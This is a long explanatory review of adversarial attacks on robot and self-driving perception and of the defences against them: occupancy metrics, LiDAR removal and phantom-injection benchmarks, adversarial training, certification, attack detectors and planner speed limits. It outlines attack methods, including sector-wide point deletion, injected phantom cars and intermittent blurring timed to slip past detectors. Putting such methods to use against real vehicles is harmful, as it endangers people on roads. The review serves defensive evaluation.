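| False-free rate | 7.5% | 0% |
| False-obstacle rate | 0% | 4.8% |

Model B's errors can make a robot stop or take a detour, but only model A's can make it collide with something. The mIoU hardly reflects this difference.

Safe planning also depends on how often a cell marked free is really occupied. For model A, 300 of the 6,300 cells marked free are occupied, or 4.8%. That is nearly 50 times the 0.1% limit derived earlier, which assumes a crash is 1,000 times as bad as a stop.

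A high free-space IoU can hide poor detection of thin obstacles. *SkyShield* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simulated dataset for drones flying below 20 metres and compares a baseline network with an improved version. The baseline had the higher free-space IoU, 98.49% against 98.30%, but its IoU for thin structures such as poles and wires was only 5.57%, compared with 12.80% for the improved network. Free space fills about 83% of the dataset's voxels and thin structures fill 0.26%, so a model could label every pole and wire as free, make no other mistake, and still have a free-space IoU of 99.7%.

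All these measures also depend on accurate labels. *UniOcc* (2025), a benchmark for occupancy prediction, warns that voxel scores can penalise a model for predicting more than the labels contain. If the labels lack a glass door because the LiDAR missed it, a model that correctly marks the door is scored as predicting a false obstacle, while one that marks the space as free is scored as correct.

### Where the error is and how long it lasts

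The false-free rate weights all occupied cells equally, although missing a chair just ahead is more dangerous than an error along a distant wall. Suppose each of the 10,000 cells is 5 centimetres wide, so the map covers 5 by 5 metres, and model A's 300 errors lie along a wall 4.5 metres from the robot. Model C misses a chair that fills 100 cells two metres ahead, and makes no other errors.

Gao and colleagues weight each error by how soon the drone could reach it. If $t$ is the distance to the voxel divided by the drone's speed, an error counts as

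$$1 + 2e^{-0.5t}$$

errors when $t$ is at most five seconds, and as one error otherwise. For a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, each of model C's errors counts as 2.03 and each of model A's as 1.45. The weighted IoU for occupied space is then 0.951 for model C and 0.895 for model A, so the model that misses the chair still ranks higher. The weights never exceed 3, so many distant errors can outweigh a few close ones.

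Counting only errors within a strict distance of the vehicle reverses the ranking. *Risk-Aware Occupancy for Safety-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports errors separately for squares of 15 and 30 metres around the car. A small robot could use a limit of 2.5 metres. Checking for errors along the planned path is even more direct.

| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Free-space IoU | 0.952 | 0.984 |
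| False-free rate | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Time-weighted IoU, occupied space | 0.895 | 0.951 |
| False-free cells within 2.5 metres | 0 | 100 |
| Planned path runs through an obstacle | No | Yes |

The path has to be planned from the faulty map. A planner with the correct map would go around the chair, so model C's error would lie off the path and not be counted. With moving obstacles, the test also has to consider where they will be when the vehicle arrives. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) therefore predicts the positions of the car and each object, and checks at every time step whether they are closer than a safety distance. The MIRAGE tests of road maps also used the planner, by counting paths that crossed a road boundary.

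The number of consecutive misses matters because the occupancy grid combines many readings. Suppose two models each miss the chair in 20 of 40 scans, so they have the same average false-free rate. The first misses it in every other scan. With the sensor model used earlier, each "occupied" reading adds about twice as much evidence as a "free" reading removes, so the chair stays in the grid. The second misses it 20 times in a row. The grid clears the chair at the ninth miss and needs three "occupied" readings to restore it, so the chair is missing from the grid for about 1.4 seconds. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 2.1 metres in that time. A test should therefore report the longest run of misses as well as the average rate.

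Object detectors have a similar problem when they slightly misplace a box. If a detector places a truck one metre too far away, the truck's rear end sticks out of the box into space that looks free. Placing the truck one metre too close gives the same IoU but only makes the car stop earlier. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of IoU that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car.

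Adding roadside LiDAR to a car's own LiDAR raised average precision by 10.5 percentage points, from 57.0% to 67.5%, under ordinary intersection over union (IoU). Under the safety-weighted measure, the gain was only 0.7 points, because the combined system tended to place vehicles slightly too far away.

### ATLAS and the meaning of "success"

An attack success rate depends on how a study defines an attempt and an error. The 2026 benchmark *ATLAS* is a useful example because it reports success rates and ordinary accuracy for the same attacks.

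The team started with 195 drives of about 20 seconds from the Waymo Open Dataset and made twelve attacked versions, totaling more than 460,000 point clouds. In each version, 32 normal scans alternate with 32 in which an attack may occur, so each attack lasts up to about 3.2 seconds.

Six versions simulate removal. Software picks a real vehicle, follows it from scan to scan, and deletes points in a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide around it. The share of points deleted comes from Sato and colleagues' physical measurements, and ranges from 100% at 20 degrees to 90% at 50 and 60 degrees. The other six versions simulate injection. They insert between 100 and 1,000 recorded points of a real vehicle 15 to 20 metres ahead. This phantom vehicle either stays at a fixed spot on the road or moves with the car. Software also removes any points that the phantom would block, and any phantom points that real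 objects would block.

The team tested nine detectors. A removal succeeds if no predicted box has an IoU of at least 0.7 with the real vehicle's box, and an injection succeeds if a predicted box has an IoU that high with the phantom's box. The injection column below gives results for a phantom of 500 to 1,000 points at a fixed spot on the road.

| Detector (scans used) | Average precision, no attack | Average precision, 20° removal | Success, 20° removal | Success, 60° removal | Success, injection |
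|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (1) | 65.7 | 62.4 | 100% | 77% | 32% |
| CenterFormer (1) | 69.9 | 66.0 | 100% | 73% | 34% |
| DSVT (1) | 74.0 | 70.9 | 100% | 71% | 37% |
| PHiM (1) | 68.7 | 65.1 | 99% | 74% | 33% |
| LoGoNet (1, plus cameras) | 68.6 | 64.9 | 100% | 68% | 37% |
| CenterPoint-4f (4) | 69.1 | 65.8 | 94% | 59% | 45% |
| MSF-4f (4) | 74.7 | 71.0 | 100% | 53% | 46% |
| MSF-8f (8) | 74.4 | 70.7 | 99% | 54% | 54% |
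| PTT (32) | 74.9 | 71.4 | 99% | 50% | 50% |

At 20 degrees, the attack hid its target 94–100% of the time, but average precision fell by only three to four points. Average precision covers every labelled object in every scan, while the attack targets one vehicle at a time and is off for at least half the drive. A developer who checked only average precision could easily conclude that the model was just slightly worse.

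The team concludes that detectors with better ordinary accuracy resist removal attacks better but injection attacks worse. The number of scans a detector uses seems to explain this pattern better than accuracy. DSVT is almost as accurate as the best multi-scan detectors, but its results under attack resemble those of the other single-scan detectors. CenterPoint-4f is slightly less accurate than CenterFormer, yet it resists wide removals better and injections worse.

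Even the multi-scan detectors depend mostly on the latest scan. In a 40-degree removal, the success rate against CenterPoint-4f rose from zero to about 47% after one attacked scan and about 90% after four. It fell to about 15% after the next normal scan, even though the other three scans in the detector's memory had been attacked.

The team suspects that training contributes to the weakness against injection. Developers often add training examples by pasting recorded vehicles into other scenes, but this also teaches the detector to accept vehicles in places where a real LiDAR could not have measured them. The evidence is indirect. Adding a memory of occupied space to PHiM made removal slightly harder but made most injections more successful, so a lack of memory can't be the whole explanation.

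The success rates are not the chance that a roadside attacker would hide a car. *ATLAS* simulates the attack equipment sometimes failing to fire, but leaves those scans out of the success rate. Its overlap rule is also strict. If a detector reports a 4.5-metre car with a box of the right size that is 80 centimetres too far forward, the IoU is

$$\frac{4.5-0.8}{4.5+0.8}\approx 0.698,$$

and the removal counts as a success. A planner would still know that a car was there and would probably brake. For injection, the same rule works the other way, because a phantom reported 80 centimetres from its intended position counts as a failed attack although the car may still stop for it.

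*ATLAS* also scores boxes rather than free space. A missed box does not show whether an occupancy grid would mark the car's cells as free, unknown or still occupied from earlier scans. The simulation can't show this either, because it only deletes points, while the real high-frequency attack also scatters false points at random distances.

### Why weak attacks give flattering scores

A robustness score is a model's score under the attacks tried, and a stronger attack can only lower it. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) repeats the well-known advice that researchers should use adaptive attacks, combine different kinds of attack, and check that each attack has converged, meaning that running it longer would do no more damage.

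Testing a segmentation model with only a weak attack can make its defence look much stronger than it is. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* retested 22 models that developers had trained to resist attacks. The team ran ten attacks on every image, changed each colour value by at most 8 of 255 brightness steps, and kept the most damaging result for each image. One defended DeepLabv3 model had an mIoU of 49.6% on clean street scenes. The weakest attack lowered this only to 45.3%, but the strongest single attack lowered it to 0.6%, and the combined attacks lowered it to 0.02%.

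Accuracy fell almost to zero in this way for every model trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. Models trained only on attacked images kept some accuracy, but they did much worse on clean images than ordinary models. One such PSPNet had an mIoU of 20.3% under attack and 31.2% on clean images, where an ordinary PSPNet scored 66.3%.

Pooling pixels across images can also hide failures on small objects. Suppose a model correctly labels a chair of 9,900 pixels in one image and misses a chair of 100 pixels in another. Pooling the pixels gives an IoU of 99%, while averaging the two images' scores gives 50%. The best defended models in the retest were weak on small objects. One scored 32.8% under attack with pooling but 13.2% with averaging by image, and in the example images the attacks made the models miss small birds but still label most of a large one. Distant obstacles look small,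 and a fast vehicle most needs to detect obstacles while they are far away.

The problem persists in newer work. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) collects published results in which the score of a PSPNet trained on attacked images falls from 74.8% to between 17% and 21% under attacks of only ten steps. In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe an attack that starts with the pixels the model classifies with the least confidence and spreads to the others. They report that it is more effective than existing methods, so scores from older attacks may again be too high.

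### Errors in forecast occupancy

Planning a path requires predicting which space will be free when the vehicle gets there. Some networks therefore use the last few occupancy grids to forecast occupancy over the next few seconds. OccStress, a benchmark first released as *OccSTeP* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), measures how errors in the input grids affect these forecasts.

Its dropout test deletes occupied voxels from the input, which creates false free space. With correct input from the nuScenes driving dataset, the forecaster I²-World had an average mIoU of 39.8% for forecasts one to three seconds ahead. Severe dropout in the current grid lowered this to 22.6%. The same dropout in all the earlier grids, with the current one intact, lowered it only to 38.5%.

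The other forecasters also relied mainly on the current grid. Across ten kinds of severe error, corrupting the current grid alone lowered the five models' scores by 17–23% on average, while corrupting the oldest grid that all five use lowered them by at most 1.2%. Relying on the current grid helps a forecast recover quickly after an attack, but an obstacle that disappears from that grid may also disappear from the forecast, even if it was in all the earlier ones.

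Ordinary perception errors lowered scores more than most of the added errors did. GenieDrive, the best forecaster, scored 42.6% when given the true grids. It scored 17.8% with grids that another network predicted from undisturbed camera images, and 15.8% when those images were corrupted. A test that starts from true grids can therefore make a forecast look much more reliable than it would be on a vehicle.

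OccStress doesn't report a false-free rate. Its mIoU averages over classes of occupied space, so it combines missing obstacles with false and mislabelled ones. Its artificial errors are random or preset, so an attacker who chose which voxels to delete could do more harm with fewer deletions. The artificial errors may also be too severe to represent ordinary use. In a comparison by Zheng and colleagues, the real mistakes of two occupancy networks had only 17–51% as much effect on I²-World as the artificial errors.

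### From stored data to a moving vehicle

| Test | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stored data | How often an attack changes the output across thousands of scenes, and which model resists it best | Whether the attack works through a real sensor, and how the vehicle would move |
| Simulation | How speed, distance or timing changes the result, including in crashes too dangerous to stage | Whether real sensors, light and traffic behave like the simulated ones |
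| Track test with a human driver | Whether the attack works on a real sensor at a given distance and speed | What the planner would have done, and whether the attack works elsewhere |
| Closed-loop test on a track | Whether the error makes a real vehicle brake, swerve or crash | How often this would happen on other vehicles and roads |

Researchers can also run closed-loop tests in simulation, where the vehicle reacts to its own errors but the sensor data is artificial. "Collision rate" is therefore ambiguous. It refers to crashes in closed-loop tests, but on stored data it usually refers to planned paths that overlap a recorded object, with no chance for the vehicle to correct its plan.

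Physical tests are convincing but include few runs. If ten independent runs end safely, the true crash rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 safe runs. Stored data can easily supply that many scenes, so it makes sense to use it to search for the worst cases and then try those on a real vehicle.

Researchers can also check whether a score from stored data predicts crashes. Liao and colleagues compared several detection scores with the collision rate in closed-loop simulation. The correlation was 0.70 for mean average precision, the standard score, and 0.93 for a safety-based score that also penalises boxes that are too far away or fail to cover the object. The same team designed the safety-based score, and the tests didn't include attacks. An attacker could look for errors that the score barely penalises, so the correlation might be weaker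 under attack.

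## Can the perception model be made harder to fool?

One of the most common defences is adversarial training, which recovered part of the accuracy that the Arlington robot's segmentation network lost under attack. It looks for the worst permitted perturbation $\delta_i$ of each training image and adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower the average loss on the perturbed images:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i).$$

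In practice, the software alternates between the two steps. For each batch of images, it holds the weights fixed while a few iterations of PGD perturb the images, then updates the weights once. Ten PGD iterations add ten forward and backward passes through the network, so training needs roughly eleven times as much computation.

The linear model used earlier helps explain why this reduces accuracy. Its absolute weights summed to 100, so changing each of the 10,000 inputs by 0.01 shifted the score by 1, more than the chair's lead of 0.6. To keep the shift smaller than that lead, the sum has to be below 60. Shrinking every weight by the same proportion doesn't help, because the lead shrinks too. Training has to make the model stop using inputs that contribute little to the lead, and some of those were useful on ordinary images.

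### What the training covers

The maximum in the formula covers only perturbations within $\varepsilon$ of the training images. A printed patch changes a few pixels by far more than that, and a mirror changes the scene itself. Even an attack that just measures the perturbation differently can defeat the defence. The off-road U-Net, for example, was trained against one version of PGD but remained vulnerable to another.

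PGD also finds a high loss, but not necessarily the highest. Song and colleagues argue that existing attacks ignore how the parts of an image relate, and that this limits what a model gains from training on those attacks. The retest of 22 segmentation models showed that stronger attacks can defeat the defence almost completely.

Another approach is to train on images with altered textures, so that the network depends less on texture. *Transferring Styles for Reduced Texture Bias and Improved Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that SegFormer models trained this way kept about 80% of their normal accuracy under a single-step attack, almost regardless of its strength. A targeted attack lowered the most robust model to about 70%. The single-step attack probably failed to find the worst perturbations, because those should do more damage as the limit on perturbation size grows.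 The reported attacks were simple gradient attacks, not adaptive ones.

### New errors in robot control

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues found in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning* (2021) that a defence can also make a robot perform worse. Their four-wheeled robot follows a person from about a metre away. One network recognises gestures in camera images and switches the robot on or off. Another converts 541 laser distance measurements directly into one of seven movements, such as "stay" or "left forward".

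The team trained the gesture network three times, first without perturbations, then with changes of up to 1 and up to 2 of the 255 brightness steps. Accuracy on clean validation images fell from 98.4% to 92.8% to 71.9%. Over seven test scenarios, the first two networks each wrongly switched the robot on or off twice, and the third did so 18 times. The third network lost much of its accuracy on clean images in return for protection against changes of up to two steps, which a person can't notice.

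For the laser network, the team targeted an error much like false free space. They defined sets of scans with an object less than 20 centimetres ahead and trained the network never to choose a forward movement for any scan in those sets. To check a whole set at once, the software passes ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. For example, if an input lies between 0 and 0.2 and its weight is 3, its contribution lies between 0 and 0.6. The resulting bounds are often wider than necessary, but they hold for every scan in the set.

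| Training | Scans the guarantee covers | Validation accuracy | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Level 1 | At least three neighbouring readings under 20 cm | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| Level 2 | At least one reading under 20 cm | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| Level 3 | As level 2, with the other readings up to 4 m instead of 3 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The standard network was the only one to complete every scenario, but an attacker could make it choose "forward" when a large object was 10 centimetres in front of it. The other three networks are guaranteed not to do this within the defined sets, even under an adaptive attack.

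The level 1 network failed to get around boxes and through a narrow hallway, and the level 2 network also failed at a gate. All these failures happened while the robot was driving forwards. Lechner and colleagues (2021) had predicted that errors would gather just outside the protected sets, where objects are close but not dangerously so. Their proof assumes that the loss outside the sets stays above the limit enforced inside them, which is most of what it concludes, so the experiment is better evidence. The failures fit a network that drives forwards too rarely near objects, which would amount to replacing false free space with false obstacles.

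The result may be less severe for free-space detection. The laser network controlled the motors directly, so one wrong output could spoil a run. A segmentation network usually feeds a map that combines many readings, so isolated errors may average out.

A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), tested 456 models with larger networks and newer training methods. One task was steering a simulated car from camera images, with 100 runs each in summer, winter, autumn and at night. The training images came only from summer and winter. Most networks with standard training completed all 200 summer and winter runs without leaving the road. None of the networks trained against strong perturbations could drive safely, and adversarial training made autumn driving especially poor. The team didn't attack the car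 during these runs, so the results show how adversarial training affects normal driving but not how well it protects against attacks.

The gesture results are more encouraging than the team's conclusion that the lost accuracy still outweighs the improvements by an order of magnitude. The most accurate standard model, a small vision transformer, scored 94.1% on new images but only 0.8% under attack. A large transformer, trained with perturbations of both the images and its own weights, scored 88.9% on new images and 89.7% under attack. The same model scored 85.9% on new images with standard training, so the defence did not make it less accurate. However, the test used one multi-step gradient attack of the kind common in adversarial training, and a stronger combination of attacks might lower the 89.7% considerably.

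Larger networks helped less with the laser guarantees. The best level 1 network reached 78.7%, just below the 80% that the earlier robot tests suggested was needed.

### A guarantee for each pixel

Certified segmentation aims to prove that no perturbation below a certain size can change a pixel's label. In *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021) do this with random noise and voting. Their software makes many copies of an image, adds different noise to each, and runs the segmentation network on all of them. If more than a share $\tau$ of the copies give a pixel the same label, the pixel gets that label. Otherwise the system abstains. For every labelled pixel, the guarantee holds up to a radius of

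$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Suppose that 75% of the copies label a pixel "chair" and $\sigma = 0.25$. A perturbation of size $r$ moves all the noisy copies by the same amount, and at worst it lowers the share of "chair" votes to $\Phi(0.674 - r/0.25)$. That share stays above one half until $r$ reaches $0.25 \times 0.674 \approx 0.17$.

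The software can only estimate the shares from a limited number of copies, and it must do this for each of the roughly 2.1 million pixels in a street image of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels. If each pixel had a 0.1% chance of a wrong guarantee, about 2,100 pixels would get a wrong guarantee. Fischer and colleagues correct for this, so that the chance of even one wrong guarantee in the image is at most 0.1%. The correction makes the system abstain more often.

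With 100 noisy copies and a radius of 0.17, the method labelled 88% of pixels correctly on Cityscapes and abstained on 11%. An ordinary network labelled 97% correctly. Certification took 93 seconds per image instead of half a second, which is far too slow for a robot that receives ten images a second.

The system also abstains mainly where different classes meet, which is a problem because free-space detection has to find the boundary between floor and obstacle. Every pixel of a chair leg two pixels wide lies on that boundary. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) reduces abstentions by certifying a coarser class when the exact one is unstable. This suits navigation well, because a planner can avoid an "obstacle" without knowing whether it is a chair or a table.

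### Faster certificates

A newer method needs only one pass through the network. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, build networks with a known Lipschitz constant $K$, meaning that a change of size $r$ in the image can change the output by at most $Kr$. If the leading class is ahead by a margin $m$, the label can't change until the perturbation reaches

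$$r = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,K}.$$

With $K = 1$ and the chair's lead of 0.6, the radius is 0.42. An attacker also has to use the same perturbation for all the pixels. If each pixel of the chair has a radius of 0.01, a perturbation of size 0.1 can change the labels of at most 100 of them, because the squares of the radii add up.

The table compares this method with noise and voting on Cityscapes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. It counts an abstention as an error.

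| Method | Guaranteed correct, radius 0.1 | Guaranteed correct, radius 0.17 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network | 81.8% | 77.3% | about 0.1 s |
| Noise and voting | 83.1% | 84.8% | about 60 s |

Noise and voting did better at the larger radius partly because the team used 120 noisy copies there and 80 at the smaller one. The Lipschitz network is about 600 times faster, which is fast enough for certification on a moving vehicle, at least with the data-centre processor used in the test. The design excludes standard transformers such as SegFormer, because their attention layers have no fixed Lipschitz constant.

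Pixel accuracy is again a poor measure of the more dangerous error. In a medical test, Massena and colleagues could certify only that an attack within a radius of 0.1 would make the network miss no more than 61% of a polyp's pixels. A 61% bound on the false-free rate would be of little use to a robot. The true worst case is probably better, since three segmentation attacks did less damage than the certificates allowed in a separate test on pet photographs.

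*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025) uses a statistical method called conformal inference and trains a small network to stand in for the large one during the analysis. The newest figures, from November 2026, are in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026), which replaces equal noise in every direction with noise that follows realistic variation between images. At a noise level of 0.5, it certified an mIoU of 57.4% with 13.8% of pixels abstained, compared with 5.4% for ordinary noise. The images were portraits of faces, so these results are little evidence of how the method would perform on roads or in corridors. A guarantee about realistic variation also doesn't cover arbitrary pixel changes.

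The same work shows that a low abstention rate does not imply accurate segmentation. When the noise level rose to 1.0, the ordinary method abstained less often, but its mIoU was close to zero. A network that labels everything "floor" would never abstain, because noise does not change its output, but it could not distinguish free space from obstacles.

### What a pixel guarantee leaves out

A radius of 0.17 is tiny. It limits the square root of the summed squares of all the changes to pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a street image of 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, a change of that size alters each colour value by about a sixtieth of one brightness step. The attack on the Arlington robot's images could reach a size of 3.9, or 23 times the radius. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of size 1.73, so the guarantee doesn't cover even a one-pixel patch.

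Masking can guarantee that a patch up to a certain size won't change a pixel's label. *Uncertainty-Based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2024) describes a defence by Yatsura and colleagues in which software hides parts of the image and a second model fills them in from what remains. Suppose the software makes five versions with different masks, and the patch can appear in the visible part of at most two. If all five versions label a pixel "chair" without the patch, at least three will still label it "chair" when the patch is present, so "chair" wins the vote whatever pattern the attacker prints. In free-space detection, however, a mask may also hide a chair leg, and the second model may fill the gap with floor.

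For LiDAR, Fischer and colleagues certified the labels of points on 3D models of objects. When the input included surface directions, the system labelled 78% of the points correctly and abstained on 16%, while an ordinary network labelled 91% correctly. The guarantee covers small movements of the points but not a laser attack that deletes them.

None of these bounds protects against the painted wall. If the paint changes a tenth of a street image by 0.1 per colour value, the size of the change is about 79, more than 450 times the radius. More fundamentally, a certificate guarantees that a label is stable, not that it is correct. If a network labels the wall as road and keeps doing so when the software adds noise, the wrong label is certified. A mirror causes the same problem.

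### Detectors for manipulated input

A detector leaves the perception model unchanged and flags suspicious inputs. Maag and Fischer look for unusual uncertainty in the segmentation, measured partly by entropy. A pixel with probabilities of 0.99 for floor and 0.01 for chair has an entropy of 0.06, while one with 0.6 and 0.4 has an entropy of 0.67. The method averages such measures over the image and passes the averages to a simple classifier, which learns from clean images and images altered by one kind of attack.

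The classifier also worked on attacks not in its training data. It correctly sorted up to 96.9% of a mix of clean street images and images altered by Metzen and colleagues' pedestrian-hiding attack. That accuracy came from the best of 40 alarm thresholds, and no one could identify the best threshold in advance for an unfamiliar attack.

The detector did worse on a strong untargeted attack that caused the segmentation network to make wrong predictions with high confidence over large areas. An attacker who knew about the detector could aim for this kind of error. Maag and Fischer assume that the attacker knows the network but not the detector, and they did not test an adaptive attack.

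Sharawy, Nakshbandi and Grigorescu (2026), in *Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Robotic Perception*, propose a detector for robots but give little evidence that it works. In their tests, a single-step attack lowered a segmentation network's mIoU from 1.00 to 0.48 with a perturbation limit of 0.02, and to 0.10 with a limit of 0.10. They don't report how many attacked images the detector catches or how often it raises a false alarm. Their two-way detector copies the first two outputs of a classifier built for about 100 classes, and they don't explain why those two would separate clean images from attacked ones. They acknowledge that adaptive attacks defeat many detectors, but they didn't try any.

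Detection on small onboard computers looks more practical. Bouhlal and Brust, in *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin* (2026), used a computer designed for robots and drones to run a network that finds ships in satellite images. They compared three sources of evidence of an attack: the image itself, the network's behaviour, and hardware readings such as temperature and power use. The hardware readings were no better than guessing, possibly because they covered every program running on the computer. Using image features such as texture and fine detail, they detected all 3,000 images attacked with PGD, with seven false alarms on 3,000 clean images.

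However, Bouhlal and Brust trained a separate classifier for each of ten attack settings, and most of the attacks were simple changes such as blur, noise or inverted colours. The right classifier for a robot to use would depend on the attack, which wouldn't be known in advance. If the robot ran all ten and their false alarms never coincided, the combined false-alarm rate would be 2.5%. The study didn't test adaptive attacks.

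The detector in *AD²* compares overlapping images taken by three cameras at two successive moments, since an attack may disturb the agreement between them. Sahu and colleagues trained it on 11,210 samples from one simulated route and tested it on 4,450 from another. It made no mistakes and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample. The attacks had caused crashes in closed-loop driving, but the team tested the detector on recorded images without connecting it to the car's controls.

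The detector's perfect score also depends on its having been trained on the same three attacks used in the test. Two anomaly detectors that were not trained on the attacks recognised the blur, but classified fewer than 1% of clean samples as normal. Sahu and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the detector. They argue that adapting an attack to evade it would require very precise acoustic or electromagnetic signals, but this doesn't apply to one of their three attacks, which edits the image digitally.

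### Hundreds of false alarms an hour

A robot that processes ten frames a second checks 36,000 an hour. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, which looks excellent in a test, it would get 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds.

Nearly all of an attack detector's alarms would be false because attacks are rare. Suppose a robot processes 10 frames per second and faces one five-second attack in 1,000 hours of operation. A detector that flags 99% of attacked frames and 1% of clean ones would raise about 50 true alarms and 360,000 false ones, so only about 1 in 7,300 alarms would be real.

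*AD²* reports no false alarms in 1,780 clean samples, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.17% (at 95% confidence), which would mean about 60 false alarms an hour.

The usual remedy is to combine alarms over time, for example by responding only when several frames in a row are flagged. How well this works depends on whether the errors are independent. The last column below assumes the same overall false-alarm rate of 1%, but gives each false alarm a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, as might happen with a strange shadow or a shiny floor. It counts each unbroken run of false alarms once.

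| Rule | Independent errors | Persistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| One flagged frame | About 360 an hour | 36 an hour |
| Three in a row | One every 28 hours | 29 an hour |
| Five in a row | One every 32 years | 24 an hour |

Developers therefore need to measure false alarms on continuous recordings from the places where the robot will work, because separate images can't be used to measure how long a false alarm lasts.

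An alarm that waits for three frames is usually fast enough to protect an occupancy grid. With the limits described earlier, nine false "free" readings erase a chair from the grid, so an alarm on the third frame comes 0.6 seconds before the chair disappears. The planner then has to decide how to respond.

An intermittent attack can avoid such a rule. Blurring every eleventh frame caused collisions in the *AD²* simulation, yet it would never produce three flagged frames in a row. Counting alarms over ten seconds would reveal the attack, since there would be about nine instead of the one expected by chance. However, a car at 60 km/h travels 167 metres in that time.

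## How can a robot avoid acting on a false clear path?

Even when an attack goes undetected, a planner can prevent some collisions by letting the robot move only into space that its sensors have measured and found free. If an attack removes the laser returns from a chair in a corridor, the planner treats the gap as unknown and stops the robot.

The rule doesn't help against false ground, such as the road reflected in a mirror, so the robot also needs ways to check its evidence of free space.

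### The cost of blocked routes

A robot that treats every gap in its data as impassable will often get stuck, because dark surfaces absorb laser pulses and furniture hides the floor behind it. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, measured how wrongly blocked space can affect VLFM, a navigation system that searches a home for a named object by driving to the edges of known free space. In simulated homes, VLFM succeeded 68.2% of the time with a depth sensor. When a neural network estimated depth from colour images instead, the success rate fell to 10.8%, although the estimates were off by only about 10% on average.

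The network placed the same wall at slightly different distances from different viewpoints. The map kept every position, so the walls thickened until they closed off doorways, and the search ended when no edges were left to explore. False obstacles blocked the doorways here, but an unknown patch caused by missing data would block the robot in the same way.

A planner can reduce this drawback by planning routes through unknown space, as long as the robot can always stop before it leaves the space it has verified as clear. As the robot approaches the unknown space, its sensors usually get a better view, and the planner can confirm or reject the route.

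### A speed limit from the verified distance

Whether the robot can stop in time depends on its speed. Solving the earlier stopping-distance formula for speed gives the highest safe speed for a verified free distance $d$, with delay $t$ and deceleration $a$:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(at)^2 + 2ad} - at.$$

For a car with 10 metres of verified free space, a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², this is

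$$\sqrt{3^2 + 2 \times 6 \times 10} - 3 \approx 8.4\ \text{m/s},$$

or about 30 km/h. Doubling the distance to 20 metres raises the limit only to 46 km/h, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The indoor robot, which brakes more gently, may travel at 1.15 metres per second with one verified metre ahead.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) derives the same limit for a car with LiDAR. The verified distance can't exceed the LiDAR's current range, which fog reduces, or the distance at which the software reliably detects the lowest obstacle that matters. A safety margin is then subtracted. With a range of 75 metres and no margin, the braking figures above would allow a speed of about 98 km/h.

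The limit applies to stationary obstacles. If another car is approaching at the same speed and brakes equally hard, each car has only half the distance to stop, so ten metres of free space allows a top speed of 19 km/h.

Under this rule, the Zoox robotaxi that drove into smoke at a fire scene would have had to slow down and stop at the edge of the smoke. An attacker can force the same stop by blinding a sensor, which would block the road instead of risking a collision.

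### Looking for laser shadows

A solid object leaves an empty shadow behind it in a point cloud, which can help reveal an attack. A shadow with no object in front of it may mean that an attacker has removed an object from the point cloud, and a reported object without a shadow may be fake.

*Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) uses this principle to defend against fake cars. Earlier attackers had needed only 60 false points to make a detector report a nearby car, although a real car at that distance returns about 2,000. A real car can return so few points if something hides most of it, but the detectors didn't check whether anything did. The team exploited this missing check to make three detectors report fake cars in about 80% of attempts, without knowing the models' internals.

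The CARLO defence estimates how much of the space inside a reported car laser pulses have passed through, and what share of the points in the car's direction lie behind it. Few pulses get through a real car. CARLO cut the average attack success rate to 5.5%, and a redesigned detector cut it to 2.3%. An adaptive attack meant to shrink the fake car's outline, so that less of it would look empty, also failed against CARLO.

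A check like this can create false free space if it dismisses a real car. About 0.5% of the objects that CARLO rejected were real, all of them at least 40 metres away. The team argues that cars this distant don't affect immediate driving, but by the formula above, a vehicle can stop within 40 metres only from speeds up to 69 km/h.

CARLO also makes removal attacks slightly easier, as Cao and colleagues found when they tested it against their laser attack. The attack had to be 3.34 degrees wide on average to hide a pedestrian from the detector PointPillars, but only 2.7 degrees wide with CARLO added. A pedestrian who has lost most of their points looks like a fake one, so CARLO discards the few detections that survive.

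*Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Hau, Demetriou and Lupu, 2022) describes software that looks for hidden obstacles by working back from their shadows. The software examines a thin layer near the ground in an area 10 metres wide and 30 metres long ahead of the car. It groups empty cells into shadows and traces lines from each shadow back to the LiDAR. Any points on those lines that don't belong to a reported object may come from an obstacle that the detector missed.

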